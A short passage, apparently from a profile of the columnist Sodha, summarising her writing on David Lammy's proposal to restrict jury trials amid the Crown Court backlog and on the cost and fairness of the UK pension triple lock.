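Sodha has also written about jury trials. In December 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, who had earlier rejected *Service Nation*'s funding plan, proposed that judges should sit without juries in many cases where the likely sentence was three years or less. The Crown Court had a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases, and some victims and defendants were waiting years for a trial. Critics blamed the delays on closed courtrooms and a shortage of lawyers. They could also cite Lammy's own 2017 review of how the justice system treats ethnic minorities, which had found that juries were one of its fairer parts.

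Sodha has written about the pension triple lock, which raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent. The problem is that the pension can rise faster than both prices and wages. If prices rise by 10 per cent one year while wages stand still, and wages rise by 10 per cent the next while prices stand still, both end up 10 per cent higher but the pension rises by 21 per cent. In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, put the extra cost at £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, about three times the original estimate. The rule's defenders reply that many pensioners have little other income, and that younger workers will eventually draw the higher pension too. Younger workers will benefit only if governments keep the rule, or at least the gains from it, until they retire.
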